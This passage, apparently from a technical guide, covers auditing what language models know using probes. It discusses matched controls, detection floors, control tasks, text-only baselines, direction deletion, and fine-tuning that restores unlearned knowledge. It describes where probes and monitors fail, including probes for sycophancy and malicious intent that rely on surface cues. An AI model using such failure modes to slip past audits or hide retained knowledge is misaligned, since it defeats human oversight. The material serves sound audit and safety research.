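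It is safer to estimate a probe's sensitivity across relations than across individual facts. If a probe works on three of ten comparable relations that the model knows, its sensitivity for a new relation is about 0.3, however many facts each relation contains. A negative result for the whole relation would then leave a probability of about 42% that the model knows it.

### Matched controls

To estimate sensitivity, an auditor can run the same probe on harmless facts that the model demonstrably knows. These controls have to resemble the audited facts in the ways that affect whether a probe works. If the audited fact is the melting point of a hazardous compound, capitals are a poor control and the melting points of harmless compounds are a better one. The auditor should match five things:

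- **Answer-set size.** The control compounds should have about as many different melting points as the hazardous ones.
- **Direction.** If the audit goes from the compound to its melting point, the controls should too, because a model may not recall the fact in reverse.
- **Number of steps.** A stored melting point is a poor control for one that the model has to work out from other facts.
- **Salience.** The model should bring up the control values about as readily as the audited ones. A famous compound may have a melting point that the model retrieves as soon as it reads the name.
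- **Training frequency.** Document counts give this directly if the training text is public. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate it, for example from how often the names appear on the web.

A probe that finds all 30 controls could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%, or higher if the controls all come from one relation.

Choosing controls that the model can answer also biases the test toward the facts that are easiest to get out of the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models hold but don't state. They asked three open models 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A linear probe then scored each answer using the model's hidden states for the question and answer together. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one,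 although the model had never produced it. The researchers had added those correct answers by hand, and some of the top rankings may be luck. But if models hold such facts, a probe's sensitivity on facts they readily state doesn't show how well it would find the rest.

Unlearning makes this worse because it changes the hidden states that the probe reads. The auditor can suppress the harmless control facts too, using a method that can be switched off, such as redirecting hidden states while the model runs. Because this suppression is reversible, the facts must still be in the model, and each one the probe misses lowers its measured sensitivity. This works best if the reversible method disturbs the hidden states in much the same way as the unlearning under audit.

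Planting facts during training gives even better controls, because the auditor knows what the model has seen. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had put a random part of a benchmark's test questions into its training text 50 times. Braun's linear probe could not reliably distinguish these questions from the ones left out. If the same probe found no contamination in another model, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model is clean.

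Braun recommends reporting every null result with a detection floor, the smallest effect the test would reliably detect. In simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly one to two percentage points in probe accuracy between the first layer and the best one. The simulations didn't cover all the problems that arise with real models. In one test on a version of the model that had seen the questions seven times, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline.

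### Guarding against false positives

A probe can also appear to find information that the model doesn't encode. One early safeguard is to test the probe on a control task with random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied this test to probes that identify words' parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words.

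Later work questioned what the comparison measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are unlike real language because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores fell sharply on states from a random model. The scores therefore depend on the states as well as the probe, so they are hard to compare across models.

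Memorising subjects also doesn't help a probe with new ones, so a probe trained on random labels should score at chance when the test uses only new subjects. A higher score suggests that information has leaked from the training set into the test. A more demanding control keeps some of the real structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that could score well just by inferring a state's position, because success rates differ between positions. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. For capitals, an auditor could shuffle the answers among countries on the same continent to check that the probe detects more than the continent.

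A second safeguard is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. Fomin and colleagues' best probe for predicting a model's future behaviour was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than this baseline, despite an AUROC of 0.801.

The test should hold out objects as well as subjects. A probe with one set of weights per answer can sort new people among the birth countries in its training data, but it cannot name any other country. For near-unique facts such as melting points, its sensitivity on new objects is therefore zero. A probe that writes out words can name new objects, but if the test answers also appear in training, it may succeed by learning which answers are common.

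A probe can also be compared with a classifier that sees only the text. On toxicity and jailbreak detection, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from word patterns alone. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01–0.03 of a probe for sycophantic answers on Gemma, and within 0.03–0.08 on Llama. Text alone can also be enough to do well on tests of what a model has memorised. On WikiMIA, a benchmark for detecting training texts, Braun's text classifier reached about 86% accuracy without using the model, because the training texts are older than the others.

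A probe's margin over the text baseline can vary widely between models. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly (*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, 2026). For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B, tested on two other sets of questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points. A probe's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method detects internal knowledge in another.

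Removing telling words from the prompt is a more direct test, but its results need careful interpretation. A probe that has lost the only signal it used should fall to chance, as the monitoring-awareness probe did without its tag. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telling words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes nearly always scored harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones. The probes clearly depended on the words, but the edited prompts must also have differed in some other way that reversed the rankings.

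### Testing whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers often delete the probe's direction and check whether the model performs worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction often fails to remove the information. Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer afterward, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

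Deleting what a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the model. Suppose a model stores a yes/no answer twice, as (1, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no, and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a new probe can read the answer from the second. If the model can also get the answer from the second number, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the answer.

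Jiang's remedy is to delete one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned on simple symbolic tasks, the targeted deletions removed 71% and 89% of the models' accuracy, while random deletions removed less than 3%. The method removes only linearly readable information, so a model could still use a copy of that information encoded non-linearly.

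### Choosing a readout

For some facts, asking the model directly is more sensitive than using a linear monitor. According to Calderon and colleagues, frontier models store 95–98% of the facts tested but can't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.7 for direct questions. With an even prior and a false-positive rate of 0.02, if the model failed to answer, there would still be a 23% chance that it stores the fact, compared with 49% after a negative result from an LRE on fathers. This assumes that the model outputs any answer it can recall, which an auditor can't take for granted after unlearning or safety training.

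Fine-tuning can bring suppressed knowledge back. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten news articles for 75 steps, and most of the models recovered much of their ability to answer questions about the news. Some of the gain may be new learning, because the researchers scored the models on the whole forget set, including the articles used for fine-tuning. A cleaner test would score only facts that the fine-tuning data neither state nor imply, and would include a comparison model that never learned the material but received the same fine-tuning.

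The table sets out which kinds of knowledge suit each readout.

| Readout | Suited to | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Categories with few answers, or judging an answer that the auditor supplies | That hidden states at one layer separate the cases | That the model lacks the information or uses it |
| LRE | Salient facts with one object, such as capitals | That a nearly linear map links the subject to the model's answer | That the model doesn't know a fact the map misses |
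| Bilinear probe | Relations between entities on a known list | That the states of two entities encode a link | Which entity the model can name when given the other |
| Generative probe | Names, exact values and written procedures | That a trained readout can produce the answer | That the fact came from the model, unless a model that never learned it scores lower |
| Direct questioning | Single facts, and composed facts if the model can reason in writing | That the model can state the answer | That the model lacks a fact it doesn't state |
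| Fine-tuning | Knowledge that unlearning may have suppressed | That training on some facts restores others | That a fact is gone because this training didn't restore it |

Negative results from two methods are stronger evidence that a model lacks some knowledge than a negative result from one, but only if the methods would miss that knowledge for different reasons. If unlearning has scrambled a model's hidden states, the scrambling may cause both a linear probe and a direct question to miss knowledge the model still has. Fine-tuning might reverse the scrambling, so a negative result after fine-tuning would add more evidence than one from a second probe at another layer.
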